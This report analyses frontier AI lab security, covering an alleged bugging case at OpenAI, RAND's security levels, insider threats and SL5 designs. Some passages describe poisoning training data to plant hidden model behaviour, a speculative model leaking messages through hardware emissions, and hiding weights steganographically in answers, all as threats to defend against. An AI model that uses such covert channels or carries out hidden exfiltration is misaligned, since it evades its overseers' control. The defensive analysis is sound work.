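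### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 an OpenAI team that searches for hidden surveillance equipment found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television and covered it with toilet paper. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there since about 28 September, according to *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026). Executives often used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments.

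The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October after the company contacted the bureau. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. He has not been convicted.

OpenAI told Fortune that it had used its own models to understand the device and work out which employee had planted it (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). The complaint cites more conventional evidence. Security cameras allegedly showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. He had allegedly asked a workplace productivity tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat. Investigators also linked the recorder to a chatbot account in his wife's name. Someone had used that account to ask how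 to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card, and had mentioned the recorder's MAC address, a number that identifies network hardware. If prosecutors can prove that Alfozan typed that number, it would be much stronger evidence than the camera footage, since many people walk past a conference room.

Prosecutors allege that on 5 October Alfozan entered the room and looked behind the television for the recorder, which OpenAI had already removed. The same day, security staff allegedly found his bag unattended in another room, with his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder inside. OpenAI said that before dismissing him on 9 October, it had suspended his network access, restricted his movements in the office and put him on leave. Forlini calls his return to the room a continued breakdown in security. This may be too harsh, because OpenAI was coordinating the timing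 of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation, and the footage is now part of the case against him.

The company described the device as sophisticated, with advanced encryption and a data transfer method designed to evade monitoring. But the recorder in the FBI's photograph is branded Seeed Studio, a company that sells electronic components to hobbyists. A competent engineer could probably have built it without a government's help. Compressed speech takes about 15 megabytes an hour, so even a cheap memory card could hold weeks of meetings.

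OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not cover conversations, which a hidden microphone would record. At that point neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak.

Prosecutors have since alleged that Alfozan also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. They also reported finding hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. Many of these involved what may be trade secrets, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). The device behind the television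 had been there for only about two days, so if the dates are right, most of that month's recordings came from another source. OpenAI's sweep would then have found the recorder quickly but missed weeks of earlier recording.

The evidence about Saudi Arabia's role is mixed. Prosecutors said Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in the kingdom, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported that prosecutors alleged the Saudi government had booked the flights, and that the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bond. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse said the offer looked like a blank cheque, and on 19 October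 he ordered Alfozan held in jail as a flight risk.

None of this proves that he recorded meetings for the Saudi state. A royal offering a job could simply want an experienced AI engineer, and governments sometimes help citizens who get into trouble abroad. In October, prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to advance his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. In November, his lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he had stolen trade secrets or worked as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over.

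Tse changed his mind on 24 November and agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. Alfozan was to pay half, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said. The decision concerned bail, not guilt, and prosecutors had warned in October that more serious charges might follow.

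### How experts rated the human routes

Experts consulted for RAND's study of the theft of research insights rated human intelligence routes as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from OC1 amateurs to OC5 state operations. They consistently named human intelligence as their highest-priority threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list seven such routes: bribes and cooperation, extortion, seduction, placing a candidate in a job, leverage over the organisation, former employees, and elicitation. Former employees and elicitation do not appear in RAND's earlier list of routes to model weights.

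RAND added six routes for stealing research insights: former employees, elicitation, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later helps to smuggle insights out. Only the last depends mainly on machine learning. Most of the additions matter because people can pass on an insight in conversation. A spy who hears ten minutes of a meeting may learn which training method finally worked.

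An amateur with $1,000 could use some of the same human routes as a state. Such an amateur could hardly bribe a well-paid researcher and would struggle to place an agent in a lab, but could chat to engineers at a conference or get to know someone who has just left the company. RAND explains that the routes open to everyone, which include former employees and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), succeed mainly because the defending people and organisations make mistakes. A state has more ways to exploit the same mistakes and can keep trying for longer.

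The ratings come from 20 people whom RAND consulted around a workshop in May 2025, ten of them in person. They judged whether each route was feasible, yes or no, and RAND combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that most participants thought a route could work, not that they expected it to work most of the time. RAND describes the participants as experts in security engineering, AI research, safety, and hardware and software security, so some may have had little direct experience of how spies recruit people. However, the report also draws on its authors' own experience of intelligence operations. The cases of Ding and Alfozan make the general finding more credible, since neither man is accused of breaking through any advanced technical defence.

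The researchers also warn that a lab's own AI tools can reveal information to staff who should not have it. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may answer questions about a file for someone who lacks permission to open it. In a mild example, Alfozan allegedly asked a productivity tool where executives met. Calendars and room lists are not very secret, but a tool that gathers them in seconds makes it easier to choose where to put a microphone.

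### Insiders and outsiders compared

| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | A valid login, a badge and colleagues' trust | None, until they break in, steal a login or trick someone |
| What they can take | Whatever their work brings them near, including conversations and unwritten know-how; the weights only if their permissions are unusually broad | Files on any system they reach, possibly including the weights; little that nobody has written down or said near a device |
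| Signs they leave | Small departures from normal work, a hidden second job, unexplained travel | Malware, unfamiliar devices, logins at odd times, traffic to unknown servers |
| Deterrence | Often strong, because they have careers to lose and live within reach of the courts; weak if they are under threat or about to leave the country | Weak for state hackers, who rarely travel to countries that would arrest them |
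| Attribution | The person is often identifiable, but a foreign sponsor is hard to prove | The individuals are hard to identify, but tools and targets may point to a state |
| Defences that work | Narrow permissions, approval by a second person, vetting, sweeps for hidden devices | Fast updates, physical security keys, isolated networks |

Some defences work against both insiders and outsiders. A hard limit on outgoing data makes it difficult for anyone to remove a file of several terabytes, whether or not they have a valid login. But it would not have stopped Ding from taking PDFs, and it would not stop someone from carrying out a recorder in a bag. A lab can protect its weights well and still lose its research, because staff have to read and discuss research to do it.

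Signs of misuse are harder to interpret when they come from an employee, because an engineer who opens a design document may need it for work, while an intruder has no legitimate reason to open it. Even Ding's December upload had an innocent explanation that Google's investigator could not immediately disprove. Broader monitoring would catch more cases like his, but it would also record much of what honest staff do.

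Deterrence works best on self-starters, who can weigh a possible profit against prison. Ding's conviction probably makes an engineer in California more hesitant to steal secrets, even without the espionage counts. An insider who can leave the country before an arrest, as Alzabarah did, has much less to fear. The FBI arrested Alfozan only three days before his flight. Fast detection and arrest therefore matter for deterrence as well as for limiting the damage.

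Insider thefts and network intrusions are difficult to attribute for different reasons. After an intrusion, investigators may recognise a state group's malware or infrastructure within weeks and still not know which individual was responsible. Ding's name was on the accounts he used, and a jury had little trouble deciding who took the files, but the judge found too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government. Public cases probably understate how many insiders work for governments, because prosecutors often charge theft or illegal recording, which they can prove without identifying a sponsor.

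### When a state uses both

The strongest attackers can use insiders and hackers together. RAND's scale puts insiders who act alone at OC3, but its definitions of OC4 and OC5 operations include specialists in human intelligence as well as in hacking. An insider who lacks permission to read the weights can give a hacking team a way into the network, and the team can then get access to the weights.

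US prosecutors described such an operation in an indictment unsealed in October 2018. They alleged that Chinese intelligence officers wanted information about a jet engine that a French aerospace company was developing with an American partner. In January 2014, an employee at the French company's Suzhou office allegedly infected one of its computers with malware supplied by an intelligence officer. A month later, foreign police told the company about the malware. The office's head of information technology and security, allegedly also part of the conspiracy, warned the others, and they deleted an internet domain that could have led investigators to them. No court has tested these allegations at trial, but they show that an insider can be as useful for hiding an attack as for starting it.

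At an AI lab, an insider could give hackers a working login and tell them where the weights are, which accounts can read them and which files are decoys. The insider would not need to copy anything and might leave no more trace than a few seconds with a USB drive. Suppose again that defenders have a 50% chance of catching an intruder at each of four stages: getting in, exploring, reaching the weights and taking them out. If the insider's help lets the hackers skip the first two stages, a single operation's chance of success rises from one in 16 to one in four.

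Such cooperation also weakens two-person control, the rule that a sensitive action needs approval from two authorised people. If a dishonest employee makes the request and a hacker approves it from a colleague's account, the system records two approvals without the colleague knowing. A lab can make this harder by requiring the second person to approve in the same room, or with a physical key that they always keep with them.

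## Five levels of security and what each requires

Vetting, isolated networks and second approvals cost money and slow research, so a lab has to decide how many of them it needs. RAND's 2024 study links that decision to the attacker the lab wants to stop. It defines five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, which correspond to the five levels of attacker on the OC scale.

### The levels for model weights

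| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Encrypted weights, a standard cloud host, login codes as well as passwords, software updates within two weeks to a month | Professionals willing to spend a few weeks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort (OC2) | Weights on servers only, physical security keys, penetration tests (hired attempts to break in) by an outside firm, a response team on call at all hours | Insiders, and criminal groups that single out the lab |
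| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | A few central copies that nobody can read directly, two-person approval of sensitive code, background checks, two independent layers of defence | State hackers with many zero-days |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading states (OC4) | Physically separate machines for the weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, about 100 security staff, four independent layers | A minority of those operations, and the ones a leading state ranks highest |
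| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Weights on a completely isolated network or in sealed devices that cannot release them, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers | Some top-priority operations, and perhaps most of them |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND sorted the measures by level using its feasibility scores for the attack routes. If a route scored above the minimum of 1 for a class of attacker, a lab needed the measures against that route by the matching security level. RAND then adjusted the lists in several rounds of discussion with experts, partly to add backup defences in case others failed.

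SL3 is probably the first level that greatly changes researchers' daily work. At SL2 the whole development team can still have access to the weights, but at SL3 even authorised staff cannot read the file. They can use functions that the security team has checked, run their own code on a machine that releases very little data, or work freely in a sealed-off room that no electronic device may enter or leave. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on such a machine, 50 work in the sealed-off room, and 20 copy the weights.

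One of RAND's example limits on released data is 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to leak. A thief may not need the whole file, since a model still works fairly well when compressed to four bits per weight, and part of a model may be useful by itself. But even a tenth of the file would take 28 years. RAND also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take 600 gigabytes in a year, so the lab would also need a much lower cap on the total.

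From SL4 upwards, RAND assumes that a state can defeat any software, so hardware has to enforce the most important rules. For example, a cable with limited bandwidth restricts outgoing data even if an intruder controls every computer behind it. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected labs to need help from the national security community to reach it.

### How much protection the levels promise

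RAND describes a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers. It does not give a percentage, but the natural reading is that a single operation would probably fail. At SL2 and SL4 the description covers only "most" operations of the relevant kind, so a state that keeps trying has good odds of eventually succeeding. A lab that stopped 80% of a country's ordinary operations would fit the description of SL4, but five independent attempts would have about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

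For SL5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. This is much weaker than saying the system would thwart them, since a well-informed person could defend the claim and still be wrong.

The weaker wording reflects how far the experts disagreed. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. On the top two levels, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The most controversial measures were those that would most harm productivity and collaboration. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and another four had previously done so. They knew what was workable in a lab, but many of them would also have had to work under the restrictions.

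### The levels for research methods

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which use the same five classes of attacker. A lab must first protect the underlying models at an appropriate weight security level, partly because weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. It must then add measures to protect the research itself.

| Level | Main measures it adds | Effect on normal work |
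|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects attacks on staff machines and networks; no public access to experimental models | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Encrypted, centrally managed devices; sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; formal exit procedures | Small |
| ISL3 | Secrecy labels and formal compartments; no personal devices; monitoring for unusual behaviour and outgoing documents | Noticeable |
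| ISL4 | Networks cut off from the internet; rooms shielded against sound and radio signals; strict travel rules; no AI coding assistants that run outside the lab | Severe |
| ISL5 | Security-cleared staff; no remote work; housing on site; nobody with access to more than one top compartment | A fundamentally different way of working |

The levels are based on the study's list of 44 attack routes, 38 of which come from the weights study, some with changes. At SL2, a lab can close off many routes to its weights by keeping the weights off laptops, but it cannot easily do the same for research that staff work with every day. Compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the information their work requires, therefore matters more than any single technical barrier from ISL2 upwards.

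The 20 experts from the May 2025 workshop, who rated the human routes, also provided the judgments behind the levels. They said whether attackers could use each route and whether a defence could counter it. The researchers used these answers to calculate "gap scores", which compare the attackers' perceived ability with the perceived strength of the defences. Suppose 16 of the 20 thought a state could use a certain route, but only eight thought the measures at the matching level would stop it. The gap would suggest that the level was too weak. A gap in the other direction would suggest that the level demanded more than necessary. The researchers also interviewed eight experts and later asked participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum to point out mistakes and omissions.

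Twenty people are enough to catch missing routes and to find points on which nearly everyone agrees, such as the danger from insiders, but too few to rank the routes precisely. If 12 of 20 experts call a route feasible, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 81%. That range assumes the experts were sampled at random, and they were not.

Inviting a few different experts might also have changed what ISL4 requires. Only three participants listed attacks through human intelligence among their areas of expertise, and only one listed supply chain attacks. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof and shielded rooms were worth the cost, but most with an intelligence background considered them essential against states. The study is better evidence about which defences a lab should consider than about how well a given set would work.

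### Strong protection for weights, basic protection for methods

A lab can protect its weights and its methods at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a lab that aims for level 4 security for its weights, because it thinks attackers want those most, but keeps its research at ISL2.

This lab would have to put its weights on dedicated machines in guarded rooms where phones are banned. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service could not provide this. Simple, specialised chips would pass requests in and answers out, and could not run any other code. The lab would also need confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a sealed part of the processor. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this technology, although the versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip. At least ten of the security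 staff should have first-hand experience of capable state hackers. The lab would have to vet its investors and give its security team a veto over product decisions.

The limit on outgoing data could be the hardest requirement for a company with many customers to meet. RAND's example for SL4 is 5% of the size of the weights per year, across all connections. For a two-terabyte model that is 100 gigabytes, or about 25 billion tokens of text at four bytes each. If 100 million people used the model, each would get about 190 words a year. The lab could run many protected copies, each with its own limit, but an attacker might then take a different piece of the weights from each. RAND acknowledged that the right threshold needed more research, and its experts argued heatedly about whether such limits could work without badly harming legitimate use.

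To protect its methods, the lab would need encrypted, centrally managed laptops, a ban on sending sensitive research through personal email or messaging apps, and a routine for cutting off access when people leave. Managers would share unpublished results only with the teams that needed them. The lab would also have to review any plan to train a public model on its research notes, since the model might repeat them to customers.

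It could skip formal compartments, software that blocks screenshots, soundproof rooms and most restrictions on travel. Researchers could keep working from home. Protecting the weights would still give the methods some protection, because the SL4 insider programme covers everyone with access to the internal network or code.

A foreign intelligence service that studied this lab would probably try to steal the research. It could break into a researcher's laptop, recruit an engineer or befriend someone who had recently left. ISL2 is meant to protect against opportunistic hackers, so none of these operations would need a state's full resources.

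The lab's choice makes sense if it expects competitors to discover the same methods within months, or if it plans to publish them. It is a mistake if the methods would give a rival an advantage for years, because the lab would be spending most of its security budget on the asset that loses its value sooner.

### Where labs stand

Labs do not publish their security levels, so the evidence consists of informed estimates and leaks. In a talk on 30 May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). Her task force included about 40 people from across the industry, which probably gave her a better view than most outsiders had. But she described this as her own estimate, and her group exists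 to promote stronger security.

In the same month, Anthropic reported on its new protections for model weights, which included limits on outgoing data and approval by two people. It designed them to stop attackers other than states. The company calls this standard ASL-3. The name comes from Anthropic's own scale, and the standard is different from RAND's SL3, although neither covers state attackers.

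*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from about mid-2026, put frontier companies at roughly SL3, with some of Anthropic's controls closer to SL4. For example, Anthropic allowed only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. It also limited outgoing data, but through the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware limits. Less information was public about OpenAI.

The most recent assessment is in the Financial Times report of 4 December 2026. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, while Mehta puts both below level 3. The difference matters because a lab just below level 3 may not be safe from its own employees or a well-organised criminal group.

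These estimates suggest that the leading labs made little progress up the scale in 18 months. They are not strictly comparable, though, because Thiergart described most of the industry from informal contacts, while the newspaper described two companies from security reviews. A lab can also add many useful defences without moving up, since it has to complete a whole level to claim it. Still, no estimate puts any lab at a full SL4, the lowest level meant to stop a state.

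### Why outsiders cannot easily check

Nobody issues certificates for RAND's levels. RAND states that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so two honest assessors could rate the same lab differently, for example if only one of them accepts a substitute for a listed measure. A lab may also protect its training cluster much better than the copies of its models that it runs for customers.

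Secrecy is also part of good security. At SL4, a lab should treat important details of its defences as sensitive and keep some of its monitoring systems secret from most employees. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report devotes about two of its more than 100 pages to the security of model weights, and the company redacted the entire appendix just before that section. Readers can learn that certain controls exist, but not whether they cover every copy of the weights or how often staff get exemptions.

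Outsiders can more easily show that a lab has not reached a level than that it has. One missing measure may be enough to rule a level out, as with Anthropic's use of network limits instead of hardware. To confirm a level, an assessor would need access to the systems, the source code and the results of attempted break-ins. SL2 already requires an outside firm to test the defences, so a lab could publish a summary of what the firm tried and how far it got, without revealing the details.

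### Measures, results and weak points

RAND defines each level by the attackers it stops, but a lab can only work through a list of measures. RAND relies on expert judgment to match the measures to the attackers. A lab could therefore implement every measure on the SL3 list, do some of them badly, and still be breached by a criminal group.

RAND answers that the lists should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them, and that testing is part of the levels. At SL3 a lab has to hire an elite team, show it the source code and give it an employee's login to see what an insider could steal. At SL4 the lab also runs software inside the protected system that constantly tries to send data out. This answer is good for the lower levels but weaker at the top, because no company can hire 1,000 experts for several years to imitate an OC5 operation, and a testing team cannot threaten an engineer's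 family as a foreign intelligence service could.

Another criticism is that one weak point can undo a high rating, which follows from RAND's own point that a thief needs only one route. RAND recommends covering every category of attack and building independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Testers examine each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the test.

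Extra layers help only against attacks that have to pass through them. If each layer had an independent 10% chance of failing, an attacker would get through two layers 1% of the time and four layers 0.01% of the time. But if the attacker also had a 1% chance of finding a forgotten copy outside all the layers, the total risk could not fall below 1%, however many layers the lab added. A lab could therefore reduce its risk more by finding and deleting stray copies than by adding another layer, and its overall rating should reflect its worst-protected copy.

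The lists are also getting old. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. At SL3, RAND gives a lab two days to install critical updates on staff devices and seven days on systems that serve customers. These deadlines now look too long, though RAND expected its lists to need correcting over time.

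## What it would take to resist the most capable states

RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, but the SL5 Task Force has since begun to design a lab that could reach it. Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft in March 2026, as additions to a general catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, mainly those involving buildings, chips and networks, and leaves more routine controls to later versions. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, although contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole draft.

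According to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a high-priority operation by a very capable state. Doing only one is easy. A lab could lock a drive with the weights in a vault, for example, but then nobody could use the model. Most of the design of a lab that does both therefore concerns how people and programs can work with the weights without being able to take them.

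### The isolated network and its enclaves

The lab would do all its work on protected models within a network that has no outside connection. This cuts off the routes remote hackers usually use. Phishing emails cannot arrive, stolen passwords are useless from abroad, and malware that does get in cannot contact its operator. The network could still cover several sites, including an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links.

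A state could still get in with a USB drive or a recruited insider. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore put the weights in weight enclaves, which are smaller, isolated parts of the network. An enclave contains only machines that need direct access to the weights for tasks such as training the model, running it or studying its inner workings. Each enclave must fit within a single facility. Hardware at its boundary caps outgoing data, so an intruder who took over the rest of the network still could not copy the model quickly.

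Inside an enclave, machines run only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. If anyone alters the code, the signature no longer matches and the machine rejects it. This stops an intruder from bringing in a program to copy the weights. It also stops researchers from typing commands on a machine that holds the weights, which is a big change for people used to trying a few lines of code, looking at the result and trying again. They could still work that way in the rest of the network, where the lab's AI models could also run experiments on isolated machines with few privileges.

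A signature shows that the lab approved the code, but not that the code is harmless. A patient attacker would try to get a hidden flaw past the reviewers before they signed. Nevo notes that a leading lab's codebase can run to billions of lines, far more than people can check closely. Keeping the software in the enclaves to a minimum leaves less to review. For the code that remains, Nevo wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) that organisations without specialists could use.

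### Shielded buildings

The buildings are meant to stop side-channel attacks that pick up a computer's radio waves or power use. The US government calls this protection TEMPEST. Thiergart and colleagues combine it with ICD 705, the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material.

The walls, floor and ceiling of such a room form an unbroken barrier against sound and radio signals, and there are no windows unless safety codes require them. The power supply has its own filtering. People enter through two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. They may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. If sensitive material is kept outside locked containers, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

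Racks of machines that process the weights get their own layer of shielding, which has to weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. One reason for this second layer is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out. That threat is speculative, but the shielding also works against ordinary eavesdropping.

Intelligence agencies have used these techniques for decades, so the remaining work is mostly adapting them to AI data centres. An AI data centre needs far more electricity and cooling than a secure office, and every cable and pipe through the wall is a possible weak point. The Task Force expects that ICD 705 may need an update and extra rules for AI data centres. It has not settled how much shielding the racks need, or how to separate power and cooling systems that several secure areas share. It also doubts that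 certification by a lab's own security chief, which the draft allows, would provide much assurance.

### Chips that shut out the host machine

AI models run on accelerators, specialised chips attached to an ordinary host computer that sends them data and instructions. If the host can read an accelerator's memory, an attacker who takes over the host can read the model's weights. In the SL5 design, the accelerator controls access to its own memory. It blocks the host's access before decrypting the encrypted data it receives, and restores access only after encrypting the results.

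Accelerators also encrypt the data they exchange, which protects it from anyone who taps the cables between them. Each accelerator has a secret key, built in at the factory, that it uses to prove its identity and show what software it started with. This process, called attestation, lets another machine check the chip before sending it sensitive data. The chip should also detect attempts to open it and perhaps erase its secrets in response.

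Current chips do only part of this. Thiergart and colleagues report that memory isolation and code checks on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area of the host's processor, so a flaw there could expose the accelerator too. As in 2024, manufacturers do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. That is a serious omission at SL5, because a state might get an engineer or a maintenance contractor into the building.

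Even if the chip runs only signed code, an attacker who controls the host might still arrange approved operations in an order that leaks data, though each is harmless by itself. For example, one operation might copy a block of memory to a temporary store, and another might send the contents of that store out as a result. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, addresses this by having the accelerator's own software check the sequence of tasks. A lab could instead merge many small operations into larger ones that it has checked for leaks. This wouldn't require the chipmaker's help, but it would make the engineering more complicated.

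These confidential computing protections also have practical problems. *AI Security Priorities*, which draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts, describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Microsoft is working on such systems with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. But most efforts protect a finished model only while it runs, even though training involves equally sensitive data and unfinished copies of the weights. Chips from different manufacturers lack a common form of attestation. A sealed chip also keeps out the lab's own investigators, who may need to find out what happened inside it after an attack.

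The same agenda proposes a secure weight module, a dedicated, tamper-resistant device for holding weights. The experts ranked this eighth in importance and confidential computing fourth. Employees of Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI labs, helped write the agenda, but that commercial interest is more relevant to the agenda's advice about audits than to its advice about hardware.

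### Suppliers and incoming data

Someone who alters a chip during manufacture can build in a way around all its protections. To reduce this risk, Thiergart and colleagues want labs to keep an inventory of suppliers, hold subcontractors to the same rules and inspect critical parts, for instance with X-rays. Labs would also test a sample of their accelerators to check whether they block the host and reject unsigned software.

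Testing a sample of chips works well for finding a fault that affects a whole batch, but poorly for finding a few altered chips. If an attacker tampered with 10 chips out of 10,000 and the lab tested 100 at random, the lab would have about a 10% chance of testing an altered one. Even if it did, it might miss a well-hidden change. Labs cannot avoid the problem by switching suppliers, because few companies make accelerators powerful enough for frontier AI.

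An attacker may also be able to poison a model by planting the right text on public websites. A model that trains on that text learns a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. At SL5, all outside data, including training text, images, code and prompts, would first go to a staging area physically separate from the lab's internal systems. Software would screen it there, and people would review at least a sample of whatever the software flagged.

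According to the paper, no available method can reliably detect poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker, and it lists this problem among its three main open questions. Training sets are too large for human review to make up for weak software. If a lab screened 20 trillion tokens of training text and the software flagged one in 10,000, people would have 2 billion tokens to read. At 250 words a minute, that is about 50 years of full-time work for one person. The lab would record which version of the software had checked which data, so that it could repeat the screening when detection improved, but by then it might already have trained a model on the poisoned text.

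### Egress limits in numbers

The cap on data leaving an enclave is probably the strongest part of the design, because it works even if every alarm fails. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) lists strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences. The draft standard does not specify an exact rate, because the right rate depends on the model's size and how long the lab wants to delay a thief.

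The table shows how long it would take to exfiltrate different secrets at three transfer rates. The slowest rate is one of the example limits in RAND's 2024 study.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabyte a second | At 10 kilobytes a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 12 days | 3 years | 285 years |
| The same weights, compressed to a tenth | 100 gigabytes | 28 hours | 4 months | 28 years |
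| Source code | 25 megabytes | 25 seconds | 42 minutes | 2.6 days |
| Description of a training method | 10 kilobytes | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 90 seconds |
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | Almost instantly | Almost instantly | 0.3 seconds |

At 10 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about three years to remove a one-terabyte model, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. At about 1 megabyte a second, the theft would take twelve days, which gives the lab some time to notice, but not much.

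Compression can shorten these times considerably. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, studied models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that the weights contain two to ten times less information than their stored size suggests. A thief could in theory shrink the file by that much and later restore every number exactly. A lab should therefore base its limit on the compressed size. Limits also add up across separate enclaves, so 100 enclaves limited to 10 kilobytes a second each can release as much as one limited to a megabyte a second.

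**Egress limits can protect weights, but no usable limit would protect algorithmic insights.** At the rate that holds the weights back for three years, a 10-kilobyte description of a training method takes one second to leave. RAND's much stricter limit delays it by only a minute and a half. The isolated network and shielded rooms give research some protection, but the people who work there can still leave with what they remember.

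An encryption key is so small that a limit on outgoing data would not even delay its theft. A thief who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights from somewhere outside the enclave needs only the key to read them. The lab has to protect its keys and backups as carefully as the weights themselves.

Egress limits also work only if the model is much larger than the output the lab needs from it. That may not be true in the automated research lab for which Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft. Suppose 10,000 AI agents each produce 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token. Together they would produce 2 megabytes a second, 200 times what a limit of 10 kilobytes a second allows. The lab could keep the agents' step-by-step reasoning inside the enclave and release only their conclusions. It could also have the most capable model write a general plan for an experiment and leave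 the details to a weaker model outside.

### Letting answers out to customers

The SL5 network has no public connection, so a lab could not use it to sell access to a model over the internet. The draft is for models that a lab uses internally. A model that serves customers has to send out text, often hundreds of gigabytes a day according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. At 300 gigabytes a day, that traffic could carry out a one-terabyte model in just over three days. Serving customers also spreads the weights more widely. According to *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling how weights are arranged in a chip's memory, providers run the same unchanged files on rented chips and in shared data centres.

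An attacker who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. In a simple version, the word "big" stands for 0 and "large" for 1. An outside accomplice could pose as a customer, ask harmless questions and collect the hidden data from the answers.

Rinberg and colleagues found a way to leave much less room for such messages. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and software then picks one using numbers that look random but come from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore get almost exactly the same answer. The lab records all three and the answer, and a separate, trusted server recalculates a random sample of answers. A token that this process would not have produced may be part of a hidden message or a sign of a software fault.

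Honest runs do not match perfectly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. The method therefore scores how likely each token is after allowing for such rounding. In experiments, only about 2% of tokens had more than one plausible choice, so an attacker trying to avoid detection would have to hide the message in those tokens.

Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the server can process the whole text at once rather than one token at a time. The server can also check a random sample instead of every answer. If 1% of messages contained hidden data, a sample of about 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one. For the same chance of including at least 100, which would be much stronger evidence, the sample would need to be about 12,500.

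The team tested the method on four openly available models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest model, the method reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, which would slow theft by a factor of more than 200. In the paper's example, a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days to steal instead of one.

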